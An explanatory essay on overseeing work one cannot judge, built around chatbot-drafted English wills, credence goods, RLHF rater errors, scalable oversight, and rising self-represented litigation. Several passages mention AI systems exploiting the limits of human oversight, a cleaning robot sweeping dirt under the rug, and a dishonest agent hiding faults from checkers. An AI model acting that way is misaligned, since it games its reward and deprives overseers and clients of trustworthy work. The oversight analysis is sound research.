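# Overseeing AI work you cannot check yourself: faults of instruction, checking and competence

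## What it means to commission work you cannot judge

People often commission work that they lack the knowledge to judge, such as when patients accept a diagnosis or car owners authorise a repair. A person in England who asks a chatbot to draft a will is in the same position. She types in who her relatives are and what she owns, and a few minutes later she has a document with numbered clauses and legal terms. She can read every sentence but cannot tell whether the will will do what she wants, and she will never find out, because it takes effect only when she dies.

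Buckles Law's *AI-Written Wills And The Inheritance Disputes They Can Leave Behind* (2026) describes one way such a will can fail. The will leaves the family home to one child, but the client owned the house with someone else as a beneficial joint tenant, so it passes automatically to the surviving owner regardless of the will. The mistake cannot be seen from the wording. Buckles is a law firm that sells the advice the chatbot replaces, so it has an interest in the warning. It also cites a survey of 2,000 UK adults for *The National Wills Report 2026*, in which just over half said they would be happy for AI to play some part in writing their will, and around one in ten would leave the whole process to it. The survey measured willingness, and fewer people may actually use AI this way.

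The client here is the principal, the person or institution that commissions work and bears its consequences. The agent does the work and may be a solicitor, a form tool or an AI system. Calling it an agent implies nothing about intentions. The principal is still left with specification (stating what the work has to achieve) and verification (checking the result against what she needs).

A specification failure occurs when the work meets the instructions but the instructions did not capture what the principal needed, as when the client forgets to mention a stepson she wants to provide for. A verification failure occurs when the work departs from what the principal needed and she could have found the fault by checking, but she skipped the check or did it badly. For example, the draft omits a gift the client asked for, and she signs without rereading it. Incapacity means that the principal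 could not have found the fault even by checking carefully with the knowledge and tools she had. The joint tenancy is a fault of this kind for anyone who has never heard of joint tenancies, because rereading the clause about the house would not reveal it.

### Credence goods

Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives clothes as an example of a search good, which the buyer can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, whose quality the buyer learns by drinking it. Phillip Nelson drew that distinction in 1970. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, by Darby and Karni (1973), added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them.

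Repairs are the standard example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe a car that needs only an adjustment to its motor. If the mechanic replaces the whole engine, the car runs again and the owner notices no difference. Their definition of a credence good differs slightly from the usual one, in that an expert knows more than the buyer about the quality the buyer *needs*. From this they derive three ways a seller can cheat: providing too little (undertreatment), providing too much (overtreatment), or doing the cheap job and billing for the expensive one (overcharging). The car owner at least notices undertreatment, since the car still won't start, but someone making a will gets no such signal.

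Whether something is a credence good depends on the buyer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that a patient with medical training may be able to judge a proposed treatment herself, in which case there may be no credence problem. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than physicians and their families were. The direction of this gap fits the theory, but knowledge may not explain all of it, because physicians may also differ from other patients in their health or preferences.

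The same holds for answers from an AI system. Someone who asks a chatbot for a pasta recipe can judge the answer by cooking the dish that evening. If she asks whether her stepdaughter will inherit, she gets an answer in the same confident prose but can't test it so easily. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that users of AI services in general can see the price, the interface and the speed, but even after use often have only an imperfect view of reliability and of the later consequences of an error.

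Unlike the mechanic, a chatbot has no repair bill to inflate, but its draft may still be wrong simply because the system did not have the right answer. The economists' basic model leaves out this kind of error, since it assumes that the expert makes a correct diagnosis and then decides whether to be honest about it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer deliberately set aside differences in experts' ability as a problem less specific to these markets, but that problem is central for a chatbot's answers. Rewarding honesty would not, by itself, prevent such errors.

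When people hire human experts, institutions do much of the judging that the clients cannot. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, note that licensing and professional duties spare clients from having to assess a lawyer's advice, and that a lawyer who gets it wrong may be liable for damages. General-purpose chatbots have no comparable safeguards. Owens and colleagues studied 153 Reddit accounts in which lay people described using AI-generated legal advice, along with 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority of the writers compared several models or asked a forum about the advice before acting. Far more accounts mention no check, and the researchers conclude that people acted on the advice because it looked like a lawyer's and reassured them. Some writers may have made checks they didn't mention, and people who post their legal troubles on Reddit are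 not a representative sample of the public. Still, the explanation is plausible, because competent legal prose used to be some evidence of legal training, which few people could write it without. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources, and argues that chatbots present a new difficulty for those strategies.

### How a rater's mistake becomes a training signal

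The companies that build chatbots face a version of the client's problem, because they too rely on people to say which answers are good. Their method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Developers start with a language model that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. They give it a request, let it produce two answers, and ask a person, the rater, which is better. When they have many such choices, they train a second model to predict them. This is the reward model. It gives each answer a score, r, and in the usual form the difference between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a rater will pick one answer over the other:

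P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Finally, the language model produces more new answers than people could rate, so the developers score them with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose raters compare two drafts of a will, one correct and one fluent but defective. If the raters know the law and slip one time in ten, the best-fitting scores put the correct draft ahead by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Random slips narrow the gap but do not reverse it. If the raters do not know the law, and seven in ten prefer the fluent draft, the defective draft comes out ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and training pushes the system towards drafts like it. Hiring more raters of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

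A client's mistake in judging a will affects only that will, but a blind spot that raters share can affect every draft the trained system writes, because the reward model applies what it has learned to answers no person has seen. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes poor human evaluation of difficult tasks as a fundamental limitation of the method, which can persist even when raters have perfect information and plenty of time. It adds that a system in training can learn to exploit the limits of human oversight. It also warns that knowledge workers increasingly hand their work to chatbots, which defeats the purpose of asking a human.

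In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other alignment researchers, Leike (2023) presented the long-run problem as a graph. As AI improves, it can attempt harder tasks, but people's ability to evaluate hard tasks reliably does not improve with it. He expected RLHF to start failing once AI can attempt tasks too hard for people to evaluate reliably.

### Two definitions of scalable oversight

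Researchers call this area scalable oversight, and they have used the term for two problems that are worth keeping apart.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines the problem as one in which the designer knows the correct objective, or can at least evaluate it, for instance by asking a person, but doing so often would take too many resources. Its running example is a robot that cleans offices. The real measure of the robot's work might be how happy the user would be after examining the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the designer uses signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot trained only on visible dirt can score well by sweeping the mess under the rug. The proposed remedies reduce the number of full evaluations needed. For example, the robot might see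 its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts (the paper suggests a random 10% for a first experiment) and learn from those when the easier signals are reliable.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. In its medical example, a language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, along with a good deal of outdated and debunked material. The challenge is for a group of people with no medical training to get the model to give only appropriate advice, without ever consulting a clinician or the medical literature. They can question the model in many ways, but they have no straightforward way to be certain that any decision they reach is correct.

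The 2016 and 2022 definitions describe different problems, although Bowman and colleagues cite the 2016 paper for the term and Dario Amodei and Chris Olah are authors of both papers. A solicitor who must answer for 500 chatbot-drafted wills but has time to read only 20 fits the 2016 definition. More hours would solve her problem, and in the meantime she needs a good way to choose which 20 to read. A lay client with one will fits the 2022 definition, because she can spend as many evenings on it as she likes and still be unable to judge it. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour as reasons scalable oversight is needed.

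In practice, incapacity and cost overlap. The client could in principle take a law degree, so her incapacity can look like a very large cost. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* similarly observes that evaluators may in principle have everything they need, if they did extensive research, but be unable to do that research in practice. The definition of incapacity above therefore refers to the knowledge and tools at hand. Saving money can also create a gap in ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the growing practice of handing oversight to a cheaper AI system, which can look at vastly more cases than people can but is less accurate, and is typically weaker than the system it oversees.

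### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the hope for overseeing a more capable agent depends on the claim that checking work is easier than producing it. Leike calls this a very general principle. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can choose a smartphone they could never build. A programmer who would not have found a bug can confirm it quickly once someone points to the line. He also cites a conjecture that most computer scientists believe, that NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, is larger than P, the class it can solve quickly. "Quickly" here means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

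A sudoku is an ideal example of work that is easier to check than to do. Solving one may take an hour. The checker only has to confirm that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once, and that the grid matches the printed clues. A grid that passes is correct, and the check takes a few minutes and no talent for sudoku.

A building owner may understand every word of a contract clause that limits what the builder must pay if the roof leaks. But whether a court would enforce the clause depends on statutes and earlier cases that are not in the contract, and she may not know they exist. Wills have clauses like this too. Keystone Law's *Common Will Drafting Mistakes That May Create Problems* (2026) gives the example of a gift to "my children", which includes adopted children but not stepchildren. A woman who has brought up two stepchildren could read the phrase, assume it includes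 them, and see no reason to check.

The sudoku checker knows every rule that a correct answer must satisfy and has all the information she needs in front of her. The reader of the clause has neither advantage. Leike's everyday examples resemble the sudoku in this respect, because the scoreboard settles the match and the shopper's own preferences settle which phone suits her. Since the person judging already has the standard in these examples, we can learn little from them about credence goods, where she lacks it.

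Leike himself mentioned exceptions. It is easier to encrypt a message than to break the encryption, and easier to sign your name than to tell whether a signature is yours. An audience member replied that digital signatures work the other way, since anyone can verify them and hardly anyone can forge them. So whether doing or checking is easier can depend on whether someone has built a checking procedure into the task. Later in the talk, Leike doubted that there is a good system for telling which economic policies are good, but he maintained that the principle holds for academic research. He gave no measurements in the talk to support that claim.

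Even where checking work is easier than producing it, that may not help, because checking can still be too hard. A lay person might need three years of study to write a sound will and one year to check one, so she could do neither if she needed the will by Friday.

Theoretical work often assumes that there is a method of certifying the right answer. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), the literature generally treats the right answer as a function that is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI system, and places it in a class of problems for which such a method exists (some level of the "polynomial hierarchy", which extends P and NP). The paper objects that AI systems are unlikely to be solving the worst cases of such problems. Where they seem to succeed, as AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes of proteins, they have probably learned regularities in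 the cases that occur in the world, so the central question should be whether the system has learned the right function. One might also doubt the assumption itself, which fits a sudoku and may fit much of mathematics, because nobody has shown that deciding whether a legal will does what its maker wants belongs to any such class.

The bug in the code suggests a weaker version of the claim. If someone tells the woman with two stepchildren that "my children" leaves them out, she sees at once that the clause is wrong for her, and a short search may be enough to confirm the rule. She may therefore be able to confirm a fault she could not have found herself, but that does not mean she can confirm there are no others.

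## Telling whether the instructions, the checking or the person's competence failed

When a fault does come to light, the principal needs to know why it got through, because the remedies differ. Rereading the draft will not help a client who forgot to mention a stepson, and a longer questionnaire will not help one who signs without reading. Three questions, taken in order, separate the causes:

1. What did the principal need that the work does not do?
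2. Would a perfect checker who held only the instructions have passed the work? If so, the specification failed.
3. If the perfect checker would have rejected it, could this principal have found the fault with reasonable care and the tools she had? If she could, verification failed. If she could not, the cause is incapacity.

The perfect checker is an imaginary person who knows all the law and never misreads a line, but knows nothing about the client beyond her instructions. If even this checker would have passed the work, better checking against the same instructions cannot help, so it makes sense to settle whether the checker would have passed it before considering what the client herself could have found. Someone also has to establish what she needed, since a will that disappoints a relative may be exactly what she wanted.

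### Three faults in one will

Suppose the woman's chatbot-drafted will leaves her house to her daughter, although she and her second husband own it jointly. It also leaves £10,000 to a friend, who then signs the will as a witness. And it revokes "all former wills", although she told the chatbot that she has a separate Irish will for a cottage there and wants to keep it.

She and her husband own the house as joint tenants, so if she dies first it goes to him whatever her will says, as the government guide *Joint property ownership* confirms. She never told the chatbot how she owned the house, and she may not have remembered. The Gazette's *What you need to know about the right of survivorship* notes that buyers usually choose the form of ownership while dealing with a lot of other paperwork, and that couples often choose without much thought. The specification failed, because even a perfect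 checker who knew only that she wanted to leave the house to her daughter would find the gift correctly worded and pass the will.

The same thing happened in *Carr-Glynn v Frearsons*, which Estates Gazette reported. A woman left her share of a Hampshire house to her niece, but she owned the house as a joint tenant with the niece's brother, so he took all of it when she died. The trial judge found that she had wanted the niece to have a half-share and would have served a notice of severance if someone had told her it was necessary. Such a notice ends a joint tenancy and leaves each owner with a separate share. Making a will does not end a joint tenancy by itself. In Maitland Chambers' summary of *Carr v Isard* (2006), a wife's will that appeared to deal with her share of the family home was not enough to show that the joint tenancy had ended.

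The diagnosis would change if the client had typed "make sure my daughter gets the house". A perfect checker would then need to know who owned the house before passing the will. The client had never heard of joint tenancies and would not have known to check the ownership, so the cause would be incapacity. It seems odd for the diagnosis to depend on how she phrased one request. A workable rule is that the perfect checker passes work whose defect depends on a fact the principal neither supplied nor asked the agent to find out.

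Under section 9 of the *Wills Act 1837*, a will must be in writing, and the person making it must sign it, or acknowledge her signature, before two witnesses who are present together. Each witness must then sign, or acknowledge a signature, in her presence. Presence by video counted only for wills made between 31 January 2020 and 31 January 2024, so a client who relies on an old guide and uses video today has no valid will. The friend was in the room, so her signature counts and the will is valid. But section 15 makes a gift to a witness, or to a witness's spouse or civil partner, void. The friend can still give evidence that the client signed the will properly, but she loses her £10,000. Under the *Wills Act 1968*, she would have kept it if two witnesses with nothing to gain had signed as well.

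A perfect checker would reject the signed will because the friend's name appears both among the gifts and among the witnesses. The form that came with the client's draft warned her that a beneficiary must not be a witness, and The Gazette gives the same warning in plain words. She could have found the problem just by comparing the names, so verification failed. The couple in *Marley v Rawlings*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2014, made a similar mistake when each signed the will meant for the other. Either could have found it by looking for their own name.

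A client may be unable to catch the same mistake without a warning. In *Ross v Caunters* (1979), which vLex summarises, solicitors sent a client his will to sign but did not warn him that a beneficiary's spouse should not witness it. One beneficiary's husband witnessed the will, and she lost her gift. A lay client has little reason to suspect that this rule exists, and comparing names might not reveal the problem if the couple use different surnames.

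The client's instructions about the Irish cottage were adequate, so a perfect checker would reject a draft that revoked every earlier will without exception. The client can read the words "all former wills" and might pause at "all", but to find the fault she would have to know whether an English will can cancel an Irish one. The Irish High Court had to decide that question in a case that CaseMine summarises. A man who had an Irish will from 2007, with four later amendments, signed an English will containing a general revocation clause about five weeks before he died. If that clause cancelled the Irish will and its amendments, he had no will for his Irish estate, and the general rules of inheritance would decide who received it. A lay client cannot settle such a point by careful reading, so the cause is incapacity.

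She might still have felt uneasy and asked a solicitor. But if paid advice counts as one of her tools, she could catch almost any fault in a will, and almost no failure would count as incapacity. Whoever makes the diagnosis therefore has to decide beforehand what to count as available to her. A reasonable list might be the notes on the form, a search engine and a free evening. With those she could discover that a case the chatbot cited does not exist, but probably not that a genuine clause has an effect she did not want.

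### Which faults a court can correct

Judges also sort faults by cause when someone asks them to correct a will after a death. Under section 20 of the Administration of Justice Act 1982, a court in England and Wales may rectify a will that fails to carry out the maker's intentions because of a clerical error or a failure to understand the maker's instructions (Jones and Felvus, *The Rectification of Wills*, 2026). The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) explains that the court cannot correct words the drafter chose deliberately, even if the drafter was wrong about their effect.

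In *Re Beech* (1923), Mr Justice Salter held that someone who knows and approves the words of a will approves its contents, even if he is mistaken about their legal effect or has had honest but bad advice. The person making the will "must find, or employ others, to find apt words to express his meaning". In *Re MacDougall* (2026), a claimant asked the court to set aside a will for mistake, but Jones and Felvus report that the judge held that courts have no freestanding power to do so. This is hard on lay clients, because they could not have found the fault in a clause that they read, approved and misunderstood.

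The revocation clause could be either kind of mistake. If a human drafter had missed what the client said about Ireland, a court might treat this as a failure to understand her instructions. If he had remembered the cottage but believed the clause would not affect the Irish will, the court could not correct it. The distinction depends on what the drafter had in mind, so it is unclear how a judge would apply it to a chatbot. *The Rectification (and Construction) of Computer-Generated Documents* (Whayman, 2019) considers a related problem, in which bugs in document-assembly software put errors into wills and contracts.

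The Law Commission recommends that courts should also be able to correct a will when the drafter did not understand the meaning or direct effect of the words, and to save some gifts to witnesses. The government's full response was due by May 2026, according to Macfarlanes' *The Justice And Home Affairs Committee Calls Out The Government Delays* (2026). In late November the minister was still promising one "as soon as possible", Rose (2026) reported in *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills*, so the existing law remains in force.

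### Counting the failures in 1,000 documents

To decide where to spend its money, an advice charity or a company that handles many documents needs to know how common each cause is. The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works.

Clients commission 1,000 documents, and 100 of them give inadequate instructions. Of the other 900 documents, 8%, or 72, contain an error by the agent. Clients check half of the documents, and a check finds 60% of the errors. If the errors are spread evenly, 36 are in documents that nobody checks. The other 36 are in documents that someone does check, and the check misses 40% of them, or 14.4. A simple count therefore gives 100 specification failures, 36 verification failures and 14.4 failures from incapacity, or 150.4 faulty documents in all. (The fractions are averages over many such batches.)

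The simple count treats all 36 errors in unchecked documents as verification failures. By the definitions, an error is a verification failure only if a check would have found it, and a check would have missed 14.4 of the 36. Those 14.4 count as incapacity instead, which leaves 21.6 verification failures and raises incapacity to 28.8.

| Change to the figures | Specification | Verification (simple count) | Incapacity (simple count) | Verification (by definition) | Incapacity (by definition) | Total faulty |
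|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 36 | 14.4 | 21.6 | 28.8 | 150.4 |
| Only 5% of instructions inadequate | 50 | 38 | 15.2 | 22.8 | 30.4 | 103.2 |
| Clients check every document | 100 | 0 | 28.8 | 0 | 28.8 | 128.8 |
| A check finds 95% of errors | 100 | 36 | 1.8 | 34.2 | 3.6 | 137.8 |

The difference between the two counts matters most when clients check everything. In the simple count, incapacity then doubles from 14.4 to 28.8, although people are no less competent. The extra checking removes the errors they were able to find and leaves the rest. The better checker reduces incapacity to 3.6 but raises verification failures to 34.2, because a check would now have found more of the errors in unchecked documents.

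Halving the number of inadequate instructions helps most here, preventing 47.2 faulty documents. Checking everything prevents 21.6, and the better checker prevents 12.6. But this ranking depends on the agent's error rate. If s is the share of inadequate instructions, e the agent's error rate, c the share of documents checked and d the share of errors a check finds, the share of faulty documents is

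s + (1 − s) × e × (1 − c × d)

If the other figures stay the same, checking everything is the better choice once the agent makes errors in more than about 16% of documents. The formula also assumes that checking never reveals a bad instruction, which is probably too pessimistic, since a client who reads her draft may notice that her stepson is missing.

The 60% figure is ambiguous too. It could mean that clients can recognise six errors in ten and will never recognise the other four. It could also mean that they can recognise every error but overlook each one four times in ten, in which case the 28.8 errors left after everyone has checked are all verification failures and none are due to incapacity. A second reading would distinguish the two explanations, because clients would find another 17.3 of the 28.8 errors if the misses were independent slips, and none if they were due to ignorance.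 An institution could test this by planting known errors in documents and asking the same people to check them twice. Experiments on lay checkers can supply more realistic detection rates, but an average rate from a single reading would not resolve the ambiguity.

### Is incapacity a separate cause?

One might object that incapacity lies behind the other two causes. The client never mentioned the joint tenancy because she did not know that it mattered. The Law Commission reports evidence from those it consulted that most people do not know that marriage automatically revokes an existing will. A client who plans to marry may therefore see no reason to tell the chatbot, and her instructions are then inadequate because of what she doesn't know. People may also skip a check because they do not know what it is for.

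In the invented figures, incapacity by definition accounts for 28.8 of the 150.4 faulty documents, or about 19%. If ignorance also causes every inadequate instruction, the share rises to about 86%. An institution that accepted the higher figure might decide that its clients should not commission such documents alone, while one that accepted the lower figure might improve its forms.

People can also make mistakes when they know enough to avoid them. A specialist in inheritance law can forget to mention her own stepson, or sign her own will without reading it. The client whose friend was a witness had the knowledge she needed, because the warning was in front of her, but she did not use it.

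The remedies also differ. A form with the question "Does anyone else own the house with you?" can prevent the fault with the house even if the client learns nothing about joint tenancies. The form works only because a competent person wrote it, so someone could still argue that incapacity is the root cause. But the client relies on that person's competence without gaining it, and the practical remedy was still to change how she gave her instructions. It therefore seems more useful to reserve "incapacity" for faults that a principal could not have found by checking, and to note separately whether ignorance led to a failure of another kind.

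In *Carr-Glynn*, the trial judge found that the woman would have served the notice if someone had told her she needed to. His finding suggests a test that also works for other faults. If the principal would have acted differently once she knew the rule, ignorance contributed to the failure. By this test, ignorance probably contributed to the joint tenancy failure. The friend's gift is different, because the client already had the rule in writing and it made no difference.

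### Bad agents, and a comparison with delegation games

The three causes describe how a fault got past the principal, not who made it, and an agent can be to blame under any of them. An incompetent agent makes more errors. If the error rate doubles from 8% to 16%, failures of verification and incapacity both double, while specification failures stay at 100.

A dishonest agent can do worse by putting the faults where the client cannot find them. If all 72 errors were beyond her ability to detect, 172 documents would be faulty even after she checked every one, instead of 128.8. A detection rate measured on honest mistakes can therefore badly overstate how many faults she would catch from an agent that has a reason to hide them.

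Professional agents can also share the blame for a specification failure. The trial judge in *Carr-Glynn* found nothing wrong with the solicitors' work, but the appeal court disagreed. Estates Gazette reports the court's view that a competent solicitor would have advised the woman to serve the notice when she signed the will. It also reports a later negligence case that describes a duty to take care that the client's wishes take effect, including wishes for what should happen in readily foreseeable circumstances. So part of a solicitor's job is to find out what the client did not know to say. When a solicitor has that duty, it is fairer to give the perfect checker the instructions that competent questioning would have produced. The will in *Carr-Glynn* would then fail the check, and the cause on the woman's side would be incapacity, because she could not have found the fault herself.

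Research on AI systems that act for people usually divides the problem differently. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) model several principals who each hand their decisions to an agent, and the agents then interact. Delegation can fail because an agent does not act in line with its own principal's preferences, which they call a problem of control, or because the agents work badly together, a problem of cooperation. They divide both problems into alignment (how similar the preferences are) and capability (how well the agents pursue the preferences they have).

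Their example has two self-driving cars, each choosing between a motorway and a road along the beach. A car that takes the motorway although its passenger prefers the view has an alignment problem. One that takes the wrong road because it cannot work out the best route has a capability problem. To measure alignment, they put the utilities of principal and agent on a common scale and subtract half the distance between them from 1, so that identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. An agent's capability, given what the others do, is

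(utility achieved − worst possible) / (best possible − worst possible)

If the other car takes the beach road, the first car gets a utility of 6 from the motorway and 0 from the beach road. If the first car chooses by tossing a coin, it averages 3, and its capability is 0.5.

Neither measure describes the principal's competence. In the model, principals delegate fully and cannot act, so nobody checks the work, and neither verification failure nor incapacity can arise. Sourbut and colleagues leave the case of principals who can also act to future work. A specification failure would probably appear in their scheme as poor alignment, because the agent pursues what the client typed when she wanted something else. But an agent with aims of its own could produce the same score, so she could not tell from the measure alone whether to rewrite her instructions or change her agent.

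They also prove that their four measures can vary independently. For any fixed values of three, they can construct a game in which the fourth takes any value from 0 to 1. The causes of failure in a will are probably more closely connected. Someone who knows some inheritance law is likely to give better instructions and find more errors, so the clients who leave out the joint tenancy may well be the ones who miss the agent's mistakes. The calculation for 1,000 documents doesn't account for this, because it applies the same detection rate to everyone.

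Sourbut and colleagues found that alignment was much easier to estimate than capability from records of how agents behaved. Judging capability requires comparing what an agent achieved with what it could have achieved, and if its capability never changes, the records may not include the better outcomes. An institution reviewing its faulty documents has a similar problem, because its files show which errors got through but not which of them a more careful check would have caught. The paper's estimates also depend on knowing how well each outcome served the principal. For a will, that information comes after the client's death, if at all.

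## Legal documents made without a lawyer: templates, form tools and chatbots

The woman with the faulty will used a chatbot, but she could have bought a printed will form or answered a website's questions instead. The three tools differ in how much the user must specify and check, and in how they tend to fail.

### How each tool divides the work

A template is fixed text with gaps for names, addresses and gifts. Its author, usually a lawyer, has decided in advance what a typical user needs. The user chooses the template and fills in the gaps, and she can check her own entries. A lawyer can check everything else once for all users. If that takes five hours and 10,000 people use the template, the check takes 1.8 seconds of the lawyer's time per document. However, a user may fill in every gap correctly in a template that doesn't suit her circumstances. For example, a will form with no space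 for property abroad gives her no reason to mention her Irish cottage.

A form tool asks set questions and picks clauses according to the answers. The provider's lawyers write both the questions and the clauses, so they can specify things the client has never heard of, such as joint ownership. The variety of documents makes checking harder, since ten yes-or-no questions that each switch a clause on or off can produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different wills. But the same answers always give the same will, so the provider can test the tool before anyone relies on it. The client can still answer a question wrongly, or have a circumstance that no question covers.

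A chatbot writes new text for each request. The client specifies what she wants, except where the chatbot asks her a question or makes its own assumption, and a lay person's incomplete question can make the answer worse. Nobody reads her clauses before she does, and in practice she is the only one who checks them, because a lawyer would need 5,000 hours to check 10,000 such wills for half an hour each. But the document deals with the cottage, the stepchildren and anything else she thinks to mention, and she can ask what a clause means.

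A provider could combine a chatbot with a form tool, so that the chatbot asks the questions in ordinary language and the form tool assembles the will from clauses that lawyers have already checked. A client may not be able to tell which kind of tool she is using, and advertising does not always help. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, challenged DoNotPay's claim to be a "robot lawyer".

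### Wills before chatbots

Many wills were already bad before chatbots. In 2011 IFF Research ran a mystery-shopping study for the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales. Consumers obtained about 100 wills, and a panel of experts failed roughly a quarter of them. About one in five wills from solicitors failed, as did about one in five from will-writing companies, whose staff need no legal qualification. The remaining wills, which included online and do-it-yourself wills, must therefore have failed more often, though there were too few to give a reliable rate for each type.

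A chatbot that gets one will in ten wrong could therefore do better than the solicitors in that sample. To find out, someone would have to ask a similar panel to assess wills that chatbots wrote for clients who described their own affairs in their own words.

Lawsuits provide evidence sooner than wills do, because a judge and an opponent read the documents within months. Most of what researchers know about how lay people use chatbots for legal work comes from lawsuits or from experiments on legal advice.

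### Whether lay people would act on a chatbot's advice

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 288 people living in the UK. The researchers prepared 18 legal questions about traffic, planning and property, modelled on questions posted on Reddit. For each question they got one answer from ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model) and one from a UK lawyer with expertise in the area. In the first two experiments, each participant read nine ChatGPT answers and nine lawyer answers, and rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

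| Experiment | Participants | Told who wrote the advice? | Mean rating, ChatGPT | Mean rating, lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | No | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 1 | 50 | Yes | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| 2 | 78 | No | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who did not know the source were significantly more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice. The second experiment repeated this result with new participants, although the gap was about half as large. Among those who knew the source, the difference was not significant. All the averages were high, so participants were fairly willing to act on either kind of advice.

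In the third experiment, 110 other people rated how likely it was that each text came from a lawyer or a language model, and they did better than chance. So lay people can detect some difference between the two, but it does not put them off. People who were told which advice came from ChatGPT also rated it no lower than people who were not told, so a label saying "written by AI" may do little to make clients more careful.

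The ratings measure confidence, not whether the advice was right. In one question, someone's father has a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated that name and said the section forbids causing an unnecessary obstruction. The lawyer assumed the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which is about breaking traffic orders for particular roads. A lay reader sees two fluent answers that disagree about what the offence is, and may well prefer ChatGPT's, which accepts the question's description of the problem and goes straight to the father's defence.

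The lawyers worked unpaid and were told to be brief, so a paying client might get a fuller and more reassuring answer. One of the three also co-wrote the paper, although none of them had seen ChatGPT's answers. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might get the name of the statute right. But readers who cannot judge the law would be no better able to notice its mistakes.

### More people suing without a lawyer

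A self-represented litigant, or pro se litigant in American usage, conducts a court case without a lawyer. In the working paper *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million civil cases in the US federal courts, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. For almost two decades, at least one side had no lawyer in about 11% of cases. The share was still 11.4% in fiscal year 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before ChatGPT to 41,490. Cases in which both sides had lawyers grew far less.

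Almost all the increase came from plaintiffs. Self-represented plaintiffs brought about 19,700 cases a year before 2023 and 39,167 in 2025, while cases with a self-represented defendant fell slightly. In all but six states, the 2025 total was higher than in any year before the chatbots.

In Shah and Levy's simple model, a litigant hires a lawyer if the lawyer's value to her, V, is at least the lawyer's price, p. V includes both the better result and the effort saved. A chatbot makes it easier to produce documents alone, which lowers V by an amount a, so people whose V used to lie between p and p + a no longer hire a lawyer. Suppose a lawyer costs $5,000 and is worth $5,500 to her. If a chatbot makes filing alone worth $1,000 more to her, the lawyer is worth only $4,500, and she files the case herself. Some people who would not have sued at all now find it worthwhile.

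If the model is right, self-representation should have risen most in the kinds of case where many people were already close to doing without a lawyer. To test this, Shah and Levy sorted 86 categories of case by how common self-representation was before 2023. The share of self-represented cases rose sharply in the half where it had been high, which includes civil rights (51%) and foreclosure (31%), but barely moved in the half that includes patent (3%) and insurance (5%) cases. For many categories in the first half, the federal courts publish fill-in templates for the complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. The increase therefore came largely where lay people already had a template, which suggests that the templates had not removed the difficulty of deciding what to write in them.

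*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reports a very similar change from about 2.8 million filings. The share of federal civil cases with a self-represented plaintiff rose from 11.33% to 16.94%, and the increase remained after adjustment for earlier trends. The agreement between the two studies is good evidence that the count is right, but weaker evidence about the cause, because both cover the same courts over the same years.

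Each case also produces more paperwork. The docket lists everything that happens in a case, including the parties' motions and the judge's orders. In their first 180 days, self-represented cases averaged 16.9 docket entries before the chatbots and 23.3 by the second quarter of 2025. The average for cases with lawyers also rose, from 18.2 to 22.5, perhaps because lawyers use AI too. Because there were more self-represented cases and more entries in each, the average court's total entries for these cases rose 158%.

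The results of these cases changed much less. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before the chatbots and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, clear losses fell from 19% to 13%, and clear wins remained below 1%. These figures show little sign that easier filing brought in weaker cases, although they leave out every case that lasted longer. Because there were so many more cases, the number of early settlements more than doubled, from about 390 a quarter to over 900. Some of those people presumably got something they otherwise wouldn't have, but the figures don't include how much anyone received. Levy told MLex, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that it is unclear whether people are getting more justice in substance, since self-represented litigants still hardly ever win.

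### Did AI cause the increase?

Shah and Levy say they cannot identify a causal effect, because everyone got access to the chatbots at once, leaving no comparison group. Their conclusion nevertheless calls the rise "technology-driven". Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the data cannot support this, and offers two other explanations. One is that household debt was rising, so more people faced lawsuits and fewer could afford lawyers. The other is that in 2025 the federal government cut back the agencies that used to sue on behalf of consumers and victims of discrimination, which left individuals to bring their own cases.

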